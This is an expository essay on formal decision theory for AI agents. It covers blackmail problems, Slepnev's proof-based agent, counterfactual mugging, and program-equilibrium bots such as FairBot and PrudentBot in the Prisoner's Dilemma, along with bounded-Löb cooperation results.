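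Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* challenges Elga's assumption that you evaluate both cases with the same probabilities. In one example, you live in Hoboken, and a reliable predictor has left $10 there if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you start out 75% sure that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. You lean towards staying, which makes you more confident that the money is in Hoboken. Suppose instead that you have $20 in your bank account if the predictor expected you to stay, and $5 waiting in Secaucus whatever she expected. CDT tells you to go, and as you set off you become more confident that she expected you to go. The same initial probabilities therefore lead to different ones by the time you act. Fusco argues that the prizes in Elga's two cases can have this effect too, so a causal theorist can give both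 of the answers Elga wants. If you faced both cases at once, their payoffs would add up to a single new problem, in which keeping your hand down need not be better in every state.

This does not settle what a supposition should hold fixed. Someone who is nearly sure of D and about to raise her hand has to give up either D or H, the fact about the past, when she supposes that she keeps it down. If she always gives up D, denying D looks at least as good as endorsing it. If she always gives up H, CDT no longer recommends two-boxing. Fusco maintains that deliberation can proceed without choosing between these, but Elga's two verdicts support opposite choices.

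### Giving the agent something to be uncertain with

All five discussions assume that the agent has a probability for D. Slepnev proposed a way to add one without changing the proof search. For a world that is deterministic except for one coin flip, his method uses two deterministic world programs, one for each result, and gives the agent a preference ordering over pairs of outcomes. The ordering depends on whether the coin is fair.

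The same construction works for D. Let U₁() be the program above with D replaced by "true", and U₂() the same program with D replaced by "false". T proves

A()=1 → (U₁()=1 and U₂()=0)

A()=2 → (U₁()=0 and U₂()=1).

The agent now has a definite theorem about each action and only has to compare the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it weights the first world at 0.99 and the second at 0.01, the pairs are worth 0.99 and 0.01, and it endorses D. Supporters of UDT interpret these weights as how much the agent cares about each world rather than how likely it thinks each one is.

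Somebody has to decide which worlds to list and how strongly the evidence for D should count, because the proofs do not determine the ordering. Ten independent yes-or-no facts already require 1,024 world programs. For the digit of π, one of the two worlds is logically impossible. The agent can still weight them equally, as if the digit were a coin flip, but the ordering alone doesn't specify when it should calculate the digit or how to drop the impossible world afterwards.

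Another approach assigns probabilities to the statements of arithmetic themselves. Instead of looking for a proof of "A()=a → U()=u", the agent calculates

Σ u·P(U()=u | A()=a),

where P is a prior over logical statements. This would fill the place of the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left undefined. If P obeys the usual laws of probability and gives T's axioms probability 1, it also gives every theorem of T probability 1. Such a prior already has the right answer about the digit of π, which no reasoner with limited time could guarantee. It can assign an intermediate probability to a statement that T leaves open, but T does not determine the number, so two priors that both respect T's theorems can recommend opposite bets.

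A limited reasoner needs a prior that gives "the digit is even" a probability of about one half until it has done the calculation. Such a prior cannot give every theorem probability 1, and we still have to specify which departures from logic are reasonable and how they should shrink as the agent calculates. The formula also has the same problem as EDT with actions of probability zero.

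## Blackmail by a predictor, and choosing a policy instead of an action

Nobody gains by threatening someone who will certainly refuse to pay, so an agent whose responses others can predict may lose money because it is the kind of agent that pays. Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail problems to show that both CDT and EDT have this weakness. In each problem, an AI system has grown rich on the stock market, and an honest researcher has its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. Amounts in both problems are in millions of dollars.

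### Retro Blackmail

The researcher has written a virus that would cost the agent and the researcher 150 each. Once the virus is out, only a payment of 100 from the agent stops it. The researcher is risk-averse and releases the virus only if the agent is sure to pay. The agent knows all this, and it can rewrite its own code after the researcher has copied that code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

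A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, because losing 100 is better than losing 150. If the theft of its code were still to come, it would bind itself to refuse. But the researcher already has the copy, and nothing the agent does now can causally affect what the copy does. The agent therefore concludes that binding itself would leave the threat in place and raise its loss from 100 to 150. If it is certain that the copy will not bind itself, it would pay 49 to avoid having its own code changed to refuse. A version of CDT that chooses policies has the same problem, because the theft also comes before it chooses a policy.

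Soares and Fallenstein run their best-first search, Algorithm 1, on this problem without the chance to rewrite the code, which the agent turns out not to need. The policies are Pay and Refuse, each stating what the agent does if the virus appears. Soares and Fallenstein describe the world in words; as a program it could read:

```
def U():
    virus = (A() == "Pay")
    if not virus:
        return 0
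    return -100 if A() == "Pay" else -150
```

The first call to A() is the researcher's prediction, and the second is the agent's response. The search starts with the best outcome and checks whether T proves "A()=Pay → U()=0". Soares and Fallenstein say it does not, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. This leaves only a spurious proof, which would have to refute "A()=Pay". But the agent would return Pay as soon as it found one, so a sound T has no such proof.

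The agent next checks whether T proves "A()=Refuse → U()=0". T proves this directly from the code, because if A() returns Refuse, the researcher's copy does too, so the researcher withholds the virus and U() returns 0. The agent therefore returns Refuse and loses nothing.

The loss of 150 does not affect this, because T proves that U() returns either 0 or −100. U() would return −150 only if the first call returned Pay and the second returned Refuse, which is the combination the CDT agent tries to avoid.

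The agent makes this choice without assuming that the virus has been released. Suppose it instead sees the virus, adds "virus" to its axioms, and compares the two actions. The following argument is not in the paper. From the new axiom and the code, T proves "A()=Pay", so "A()=Refuse → U()=0" follows by explosion. The agent refuses again, which makes the axiom false, because the researcher would have foreseen the refusal and not released the virus. Retro Blackmail with a perfect predictor therefore cannot show what an agent gains by setting an observation aside, since refusing contradicts the observation. If T contained the axiom but nothing linking the virus to the prediction, it would prove that paying yields −100 and refusing yields −150, and the agent would pay.

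### Evidential Blackmail

In the problem aimed at EDT, either response is consistent with what the agent sees. The agent has invested in a company and hears rumours about its head. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost the agent 150. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay 100 on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. In the message, the researcher explains this procedure and asks for the 100, but does not reveal which case holds.

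| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: pay | Message arrives, agent pays: −100 | No message: −150 |
| Policy: refuse | No message: 0 | Message arrives, agent refuses: −150 |

The expected losses are:

- pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6.

The policy doesn't affect whether there is a scandal, only whether the message arrives when there is one or when there isn't. An agent with the paying policy gets the message 99.6% of the time, and each time it pays 100 and gets only the knowledge that there is no scandal.

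Yet an EDT agent pays when the message arrives. Given the message, there is no scandal if the agent pays, so it loses 100, and there is a scandal if it refuses, so it loses 150. A CDT agent refuses, because paying cannot change whether the scandal has already happened.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* sets a version of the blackmail problem in an apartment complex. A truthful and reliable predictor sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor writes that either the building has termites, which would cost about $1,000,000, or the predictor predicted that the owner would pay, but not both. An EDT agent sends the money.

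The researcher has to be extremely accurate for this to work, which was not so in Newcomb's problem or in Ahmed's bet. Suppose the prediction is right with probability q, whatever the agent does and whether or not there is a scandal. If an agent that refuses gets the message, either there is a scandal and the researcher predicted correctly, or there is no scandal and the researcher made a mistake. EDT pays only if paying lowers the probability of a scandal by more than 100/150, or two thirds. Since scandals are so rare, this requires q to be above about 99.8%. (This calculation is not in the paper either.) Below that, a wrong prediction is a likely enough explanation of the message that EDT refuses too.

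The problem first appeared in a forum post by Benya Fallenstein (2014), *Exploiting EDT*. Fallenstein was dissatisfied with the usual counterexample to EDT, the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise against smoking because smoking is evidence of cancer. But an AI system that knows its own preferences already has that evidence, so smoking adds none. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence. Fallenstein wanted a counterexample that this reply does not answer, and found one that exploits the reasoning that leads an EDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

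Abram Demski pointed out in the comments that an EDT agent that knew of the scheme in advance would try to avoid it. It would send the researcher's emails straight to the spam folder, because before the message arrives, the agent expects to lose 100.2 if it is going to pay. Fallenstein compared this to a CDT agent that, before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it, drinks a potion to make itself unable to lift two boxes.

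### With the message among the axioms

An agent that searches for proofs might seem safe from this, since it doesn't care about good news as such. Whether it is safe depends on what T contains when the search begins. In the program below, A() is the agent's response to the message, and T has no axioms that settle whether there is a scandal:

```
def U():
    pays = (A() == "Pay")
    message = (scandal != pays)
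    loss = 150 if scandal else 0
    if message and pays:
        loss = loss + 100
    return -loss
```

The symbol "!=" means "differs from", so the message arrives if exactly one of "scandal" and "pays" is true. Suppose the agent has received the message and adds "message" to its axioms. The derivation that follows does not come from a published source.

1. Suppose A()=Pay. Then "pays" is true, and since the message arrived, "scandal" is false. U() returns −100.
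2. Suppose A()=Refuse. Then "pays" is false, and since the message arrived, "scandal" is true. U() returns −150.

T therefore proves

A()=Pay → U()=−100

A()=Refuse → U()=−150.

Neither theorem is spurious. For any action the agent returns, some state of the company makes the new axiom true, so the axiom cannot lead T to a false conclusion about the agent. If T refuted one of the actions, Algorithm 1 would return an action that T had proved to yield 0, but no action yields 0 once the message has arrived. So the search finds no theorem at 0, then finds the one about paying at −100, and the agent pays. Slepnev's agent compares −100 with −150 and also pays.

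The closest published argument is another of Demski's comments on Fallenstein's post. Demski first tried applying the tickle defence to the agent. An agent that knows it is the type that pays can infer that the researcher predicted payment. It should still believe this when it supposes that it refuses, so refusing gives it no evidence about the scandal, and it refuses. Demski found this implausible, because an agent supposing that it refuses would more naturally suppose that the researcher had foreseen the refusal.

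Demski then considered an agent that follows the chicken rule and otherwise takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility. This agent cannot work out that it will pay, because it does not know whether the chicken rule will apply. It does know that the researcher predicts correctly, so it apparently pays. Demski concluded that the chicken rule defeats the tickle defence. The agent's ignorance of its own action, which it needed to choose well in the earlier problems, here makes paying look like evidence about the scandal.

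### Leaving the message out

Without the axiom, T no longer contains the information that the message arrived. It proves that paying leads to −100 or −150 and that refusing leads to 0 or −150, but it proves no definite utility for either. Algorithm 1 therefore finds no proof and runs its last line, which returns the first policy in alphabetical order, Pay. Soares and Fallenstein run the algorithm on only one of the two blackmail problems, Retro Blackmail, which involves no chance.

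Slepnev's method for a coin flip fills the gap. Let U₁() be the program with "scandal" replaced by "false", and U₂() the program with "scandal" replaced by "true". T proves

A()=Pay → (U₁()=−100 and U₂()=−150)

A()=Refuse → (U₁()=0 and U₂()=−150).

Refusing is better by 100 in the world without a scandal and equal in the other. The agent therefore refuses if it gives the world without a scandal any weight, so it doesn't need the 0.4% figure.

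The agent still searches for proofs, and its code still determines both the prediction and the response. It now refuses because it scores its response in both states of the company before assuming that the message has arrived. Choosing a policy instead of an action gains the agent nothing if it still conditions on its observation, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. In the blackmail program, for example, if "message" stays among the axioms and A() returns the policy "pay if the message comes" or "refuse if the message comes", T proves the same −100 and −150 as before.

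### Whether proof ever departs from conditioning

The LessWrong user who asked about Ahmed's bet wanted to know whether proof-based choice ever contradicts Bayesian conditioning, apart from problems that turn on updating. Evidential Blackmail looks like such a contradiction, since EDT pays and UDT refuses. But the difference disappears when both methods start from the same information:

| | With the message taken as given | With the message left out |
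|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Pay: −100. Refuse: −150. The agent pays. | Pay: (−100, −150). Refuse: (0, −150). The agent refuses. |
| Conditioning | Pay: −100. Refuse: −150. The agent pays. | Pay: −100.2. Refuse: −0.6. The agent refuses. |

As in Ahmed's bet, the methods agree in the left column because a proved conditional also determines the conditional expectation. They can therefore differ only where T proves no definite utility or where an action has probability zero.

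The right column leaves more room for disagreement. Slepnev's construction gives each world the same weight whatever the agent does, while conditioning uses the probability of a scandal given the policy. The two agree here because the policy is no evidence about the scandal. But suppose agents with a policy of refusing also tended to invest in badly run companies, for reasons nobody could derive from their code. EDT and the proof-based agent would then disagree as they do in the smoking lesion problem. EDT would count the correlation against refusing even before any message arrived, while the proof-based agent would ignore it because T has no theorem that connects the policy with the company.

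MacDermott and colleagues reach a similar result for functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an agent considers what would follow if every instance of its decision procedure gave a certain output. An EDT that chooses policies without conditioning on observations seems to differ from FDT only on problems such as the smoking lesion, and philosophers dispute whether those problems are well defined. MacDermott and colleagues think this version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It also needs only ordinary probabilities, whereas nobody can yet say how an FDT agent would find out what depends logically on its output.

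They also describe a version of FDT that conditions on what it observes, which they say intuitively disagrees with EDT about Evidential Blackmail (they call it XOR Blackmail). This version can take the message into account and still refuse, because the scandal does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. A proof-based agent with the message among its axioms cannot do this. T derives the scandal from a refusal and cannot express that the refusal did not bring it about. Of these two theories, proof-based decision theory is therefore closer to EDT, as Demski said when choosing a name for it. To condition on the message and still refuse, an agent needs a notion of dependence that material implication does not supply.

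### What the agent has to disregard

Soares and Fallenstein concede that it may seem strange for a rational agent to leave out an observation. They defend this by saying that the agent acts as if it could not tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. They add that an agent choosing policies loses nothing in ordinary problems, because its policy can assign a different action to every observation. It can therefore always imitate an agent that conditions on what it sees, but the reverse is not true.

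The gain can be large. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. CDT and EDT agents that see the million take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, such agents win $11,000 on average, against $990,010 for an agent that takes only the second box when it is full. In a card game described by Demski and Garrabrant, Alice loses more money the more confident Bob is that her card is high, and she may show it to him. She would like to show a low card, but if she always does so, Bob can infer that her card is high whenever she doesn't show it. She loses 25 cents on average if she never shows her card, and 50 cents if she always shows low ones.

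A causal decision theorist can accept all these figures and reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that they show which disposition is worth having, not which act is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* traces the case for FDT to the idea that one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Anyone who judges single acts instead will not accept that the average payoff across all situations determines what to do in this one.

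The complaint has more force when the policy loses money in the agent's actual world. The standard case is Nesov's counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. An agent that has seen heads knows it can't get the $10,000, yet the policy still requires it to hand over $100. *Two Types of Updatelessness* objects that the gains here go to possible selves the agent no longer believes exist, and that the size of the gains depends entirely on the agent's prior. In the replies, the contrast becomes one between certain improvements and gambles. Evidential Blackmail is an easy case by that test, because refusing is at least as good in each column of the table.

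*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a predictor that comes back a week after the counterfactual mugging and asks for payment again over the same coin toss. The agent has known the result for a week, but its prior still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, so the calculation that favoured paying the first time favours it again.

Defenders answer that the alternative is unstable, because before the toss an agent that maximises expected utility would accept an offer to turn itself into one that pays. One reply to *Two Types of Updatelessness* therefore calls it a waste of time to study theories that tell an agent to replace them, since an AI would not keep such a theory for long. This is a strong argument for choosing the policy before the toss, but it assumes that the agent has a sensible prior at that point. Demski and Garrabrant note that the approach also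 makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

The assumption is hardest to meet when the "coin" is a mathematical fact, such as whether a large number is prime. Another reply works through this case with an agent that looks only for short proofs, a predictor that looks for medium ones, and a coin that only a long proof can settle. The agent finds a short proof that paying yields −100 on one side of the coin and 10,000 on the other, and it pays. But it finds no comparable proof about refusing. Because it is too weak to prove how the coin falls, it is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard, so it can't rule out a medium proof. If there were one, the predictor might reward every agent, including those that refuse. The commenter observes that the agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

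An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs may be able to guess that the coin is hard to work out, but it then has to decide how long to think before fixing its policy. If it stops too soon, it commits itself based on poor early beliefs, and if it thinks for too long, it works out the coin and no longer wants to pay. *Two Types of Updatelessness* and the discussion under it identify no clear line between thinking too little and thinking too much.

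## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy and against other provers

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 2 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. Defecting therefore gets a player 1 more whatever the other does, but if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, where the million corresponds to the 2 from the other player's cooperation and the thousand corresponds to the extra 1 for defecting.

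Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent:

```
def U():
    me = A()
    other = A()
    if me == "C":
        return 2 if other == "C" else 0
    else:
        return 3 if other == "C" else 1
```

Slepnev remarks in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that the proof for Newcomb's problem carries over to this game, but does not write it out. It would go as follows. If A()=C, both calls return C and U() returns 2. If A()=D, both calls return D and U() returns 1. Hence T proves

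A()=C → U()=2

A()=D → U()=1.

If T is sound, the chicken rule ensures that T proves no other utility for either action, so the agent cooperates and gets 2. The payoffs 3 and 0 don't affect the decision, because U() returns them only if two runs of the same program differ. U() doesn't include the copy's payoffs, so the agent cooperates purely out of self-interest.

Game theorists had argued for cooperation on similar grounds long before. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. If both players are fully rational and know it, each can expect the other to reach the same decision, since they face the same problem. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Many decision theorists reject the step from equal rationality to equal choices. The proof-based agent does not need that step, because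 T derives the equal choices from the code.

### Copies in disguise

As in Nesov's argument for proof search, nobody has to tell the agent which calls in U() are its own. Suppose the second call in U() is to B(), a translation of A() into another programming language. If T can prove that A() and B() return the same action, it can still derive both conditionals, and the agent still cooperates.

The equivalence has to be provable; agreement in practice is not enough. The 2013 LessWrong discussion describes a near-copy that runs the chicken rule's checks in a different order. Against this near-copy, the agent can no longer prove the theorem that made it cooperate, just as in Newcomb's problem.

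### FairBot

Now suppose the opponent is a program that someone else wrote, and each program receives the other's source code. X(Y) denotes the action that X takes against Y.

The simplest way to cooperate safely is to compare the two source codes and cooperate only if they are identical. Several game theorists proposed such a program, among them Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. The program never cooperates with a defector, but it also defects against a version of itself with one extra comment. Running the opponent's code is no better, because two programs that both do this simulate each other forever.

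Barasz and colleagues study a program they call FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
def FairBot(X):
    if T proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

If T is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let P be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and Q be "the second cooperates with the first".

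1. From the code, T proves "□P → Q" and "□Q → P".
2. If "P and Q" has a proof, then P and Q each have one. So by line 1, T proves "□(P and Q) → (P and Q)".
3. By Löb's theorem, which turns a proof of "□S → S" into a proof of S, T proves "P and Q".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument does not assume that the programs have the same code, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even search in different formal systems, provided that both systems contain a common core in which this argument works. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that assumes PA is consistent cooperating with one that assumes PA is inconsistent.

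### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think that people who see this as decent behaviour are picturing the opponent as a person. They describe someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate into something much worse, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for cooperating.

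PrudentBot cooperates with X only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

FairBot meets PrudentBot's second condition only because the second search uses PA+1 instead of PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA does not prove falsehoods of this kind. PA cannot show this, since it cannot prove even its own consistency, but PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent. With the second condition met, the first leads to the same circular argument as between two FairBots, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.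 If both searches used PA, PrudentBot would defect against itself.

The test against a third program is essential for telling FairBot and CooperateBot apart. Barasz and colleagues show that if a program of this type considers only how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot, because both opponents provably cooperate with it.

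No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against that program alone. Even among programs that respond only to provable behaviour, one can reward what another punishes. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal criterion that excludes it.

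### Proofs about the opponent and proofs about one's own payoff

FairBot and PrudentBot use the same logic as the proof-based agent but choose actions differently. The proof-based agent proves what each of its actions would yield and compares the results. FairBot follows a fixed rule based on what it can prove about its opponent, and its programmer has already decided that cooperation is worth having. The code of FairBot and PrudentBot doesn't contain the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, so two FairBots would still cooperate if mutual defection were worth 100 to each player.

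The difference appears when Slepnev's agent, with its chicken rule, plays against the same opponents. The last row of this table comes from applying his algorithm to these games, not from a published source. Each cell gives the row program's action first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | An exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
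| Slepnev's agent | D, C | D, D | gives up, D | C, C |

Against CooperateBot, T proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3, so the agent defects without any test against a third program. Against DefectBot, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so it defects again.

The agent fails against FairBot. FairBot looks for a proof that the agent cooperates, but under the chicken rule a sound T never proves which action the agent takes, so FairBot finds no proof and defects. The agent can prove that defecting yields either 3 or 1, depending on whether FairBot finds its proof, but it cannot prove which. It therefore has no definite utility for defecting and gives up. The chicken rule protects the agent from spurious proofs, but it also prevents an opponent from verifying that the agent will cooperate.

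### Searches of limited length

These results assume that a program can find a proof of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. FairBot(k) is a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. If k is very small, it finds no proof and defects. One might expect two such programs to defect even when k is very large, because each seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof that the first has found a proof, and so on until the limit is reached.

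The two programs cooperate once k is large enough. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

Critch proves this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose T can check its own proofs efficiently and proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows faster than the logarithm of k, then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The logarithm appears because a single general argument covers all values of k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. To apply the theorem to two copies of FairBot(k),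 let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with itself" and f(k) be k, which leaves ample room for those extra characters when k is large.

The agents avoid an infinite regress because the proof refers to itself instead of nesting one prediction inside another. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe the central step as building a sentence that amounts to "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". One can show from the agents' code that this sentence is true. Showing this verifies the sentence, so the agents cooperate.

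Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and each must search further when its opponent's code is longer. If both limits exceed a common threshold, the programs cooperate.

He also presents the game as a problem for CDT. No program can get the payoff of 3 against FairBot(k), because FairBot(k) never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Yet if the two programs run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, neither output affects the other, so it looks as if either program could gain by printing D. Causal theorists can answer, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that the example shows only which program is worth submitting.

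A program that searches for the proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem does not depend on the search order, so a program that tried the right proof first would finish almost immediately.

### When the proof works against cooperation

Löb's theorem leads to whichever action a proof triggers, which need not be cooperation. Critch and colleagues define a mirror image of FairBot(k) called CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it proves, within k characters, that its opponent will defect. For large k, two CUPODs each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot.

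Critch and colleagues also consider programs that prove conditionals, which are closer to the proof-based agent. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you cooperate". For large k, it cooperates with itself and with FairBot(k). DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". They include DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer.

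*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that this answer is wrong. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, you defect" is also provable, because its first half is false, and so DIMCID defects. Since a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists for large k. DIMCID therefore defects against every program, including one that always cooperates. This is the same kind of spurious proof that makes an agent take five dollars instead of ten. CIMCIC avoids this problem because a proof that it defects would make it cooperate, much as the chicken rule makes an agent do what it has proved it won't.

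### A fixed proof system and an open question

Duclaux and colleagues replace the general assumptions of the earlier work with one specified proof system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions, and measure a proof's length by the number of symbols it contains. They assume that PA is sound, study a finite collection of programs, and have checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the system can check its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker bound that is still sufficient.

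In their system, FairBot(k) defects and CUPOD cooperates when they play each other, as Critch and colleagues had conjectured. The two programs are mirror images, which suggests they take opposite actions, but an ordinary proof system might not treat the letters C and D alike. In the new system, one action stands for 0 and the other for 1, and the axioms do not specify which is which, so exchanging C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Mirror-image programs therefore always take opposite actions against each other. Since FairBot(k) never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, for every k.

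PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their results to hold for length-limited programs with the right parameters. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that runs both of its proof searches with the same limit k. It defects against CooperateBot as intended, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with itself or with FairBot(k). To cooperate, it would have to prove within k symbols that another search with the same limit fails, and that proof may need more than k symbols.

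A simple program shows that this can happen. It cooperates if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that it defects against itself, and otherwise it defects. A sound system has no such proof, since finding one would make the program cooperate. So the program defects, but no proof within k symbols shows that it does. For PrudentBot, the answer depends on the length of the shortest proof in PA that no contradiction has a proof of up to about k symbols, which logicians have not settled. If short enough proofs exist, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot(k). Otherwise, it defects against both. A longer limit for the second search might avoid this problem, as PA+1 does in the unlimited case.

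The paper also covers which programs people would choose to submit. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of FairBot(k) form such a pair for large k, because FairBot(k) defects against any replacement that defects. In a game with eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, Duclaux and colleagues find equilibria with full cooperation. In all of these, both players choose FairBot(k) with a probability of at least 1/9. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

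In the next setup, each program receives only a probability distribution over its possible opponents. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is high enough. In one version, where the required probability is 80%, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the programs' information removes 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent. If the programs require certainty, they need complete information for this. These figures depend on the chosen programs and on the assumption that the short proofs PrudentBot needs do not exist.

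### Different programs and unequal payoffs

In the discussion of his 2011 post, Slepnev called the game between identical programs with identical payoffs trivial for an agent with a proof oracle. He considered the game between different programs "moderately difficult", because the solutions known at the time worked only by favouring one outcome in advance, as FairBot does with C. For unequal payoffs, he wrote, "we have no foothold at all". He grouped such games with one in which the weaker reasoner wins.

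The later theorems let many more programs cooperate with one another, but programmers still decide beforehand what a proof should trigger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that decision is easy, because mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. Suppose instead that two programs can divide ten dollars six to four or four to six, and get nothing if they disagree. If each accepts the first division whenever it can prove that the other accepts it, Löb's theorem implies that both will accept it. The same is true of the second division, and the theorem gives neither program a reason to prefer the rule that leaves it with four dollars.

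Barasz and colleagues list extending this approach to other games among their open problems. The natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot reduce any finite game to a coordination or bargaining problem, but they do not solve that problem. With three programs, it is even harder to say what each should try to prove. For example, if the three must divide a prize by majority vote and lose it when no majority forms, any two can agree to leave out the third.

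## Predictors weaker than the agent

A predictor in Newcomb's problem could look for a proof of what the agent will do, as FairBot does with its opponent, instead of running the agent's code. In May 2011 Slepnev published a formal version of a problem by Gary Drescher in which the predictor works this way and has far less computing power than the agent. The problem is called "agent simulates predictor" because the agent can work out everything the predictor does. The agent leaves with a thousand dollars, while an agent that couldn't do this might leave with a million.

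The program below is a simplified adaptation and does not come from a published source. Action 1 is taking only the opaque box, and action 2 is taking both boxes. The predictor searches the formal system S for proofs of length up to N.

```
def U():
    box2 = 0
    for proof in all proofs in S up to length N:
        if proof ends in "A()=1":
            box2 = 1000000
    return box2 if A() == 1 else 1000 + box2
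```

Suppose the agent is Slepnev's, with a proof oracle and the chicken rule.

1. The loop is a finite calculation that never calls A(). T can follow it to the end and prove how much money is in the opaque box. Call this amount b.
2. "box2 = b" is a theorem with no condition attached, so it holds whichever action the agent considers. T therefore proves "A()=1 → U()=b" and "A()=2 → U()=b+1,000".
3. If T is sound, the chicken rule ensures that T proves no other utility for either action. The agent takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more.
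4. "A()=1" is therefore false, and a sound S has no proof of it. The predictor's search fails, and b is 0.
5. The agent collects $1,000.

A program that consists of the line "return 1" does much better. S has a short proof of what that program returns, so if N is large enough to allow the proof, the box is full and the program gets $1,000,000.

With an exact predictor, T could not prove what the box held, because that would also have proved what the agent would choose. Here, an empty box implies only that S has no short proof of one-boxing. The agent might one-box even without such a proof, so assuming that it takes a single empty box leads to no contradiction in T.

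A commenter on Slepnev's post thought the problem contradicted itself, because the predictor foresees the agent's action, yet the agent treats the prediction as the same whichever action it takes. The reply was that the predictor is right, since it expects two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. The predictor would be wrong only about an agent that one-boxed for reasons too long for the predictor to follow.

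### Longer proofs or stronger axioms

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* separates two advantages that one player can have over the other, a longer search and a stronger set of axioms. It uses PA and ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), and ZFC can prove that PA is sound. In both of the post's versions, the agent searches from the best payoff to the worst, starting with $1,001,000.

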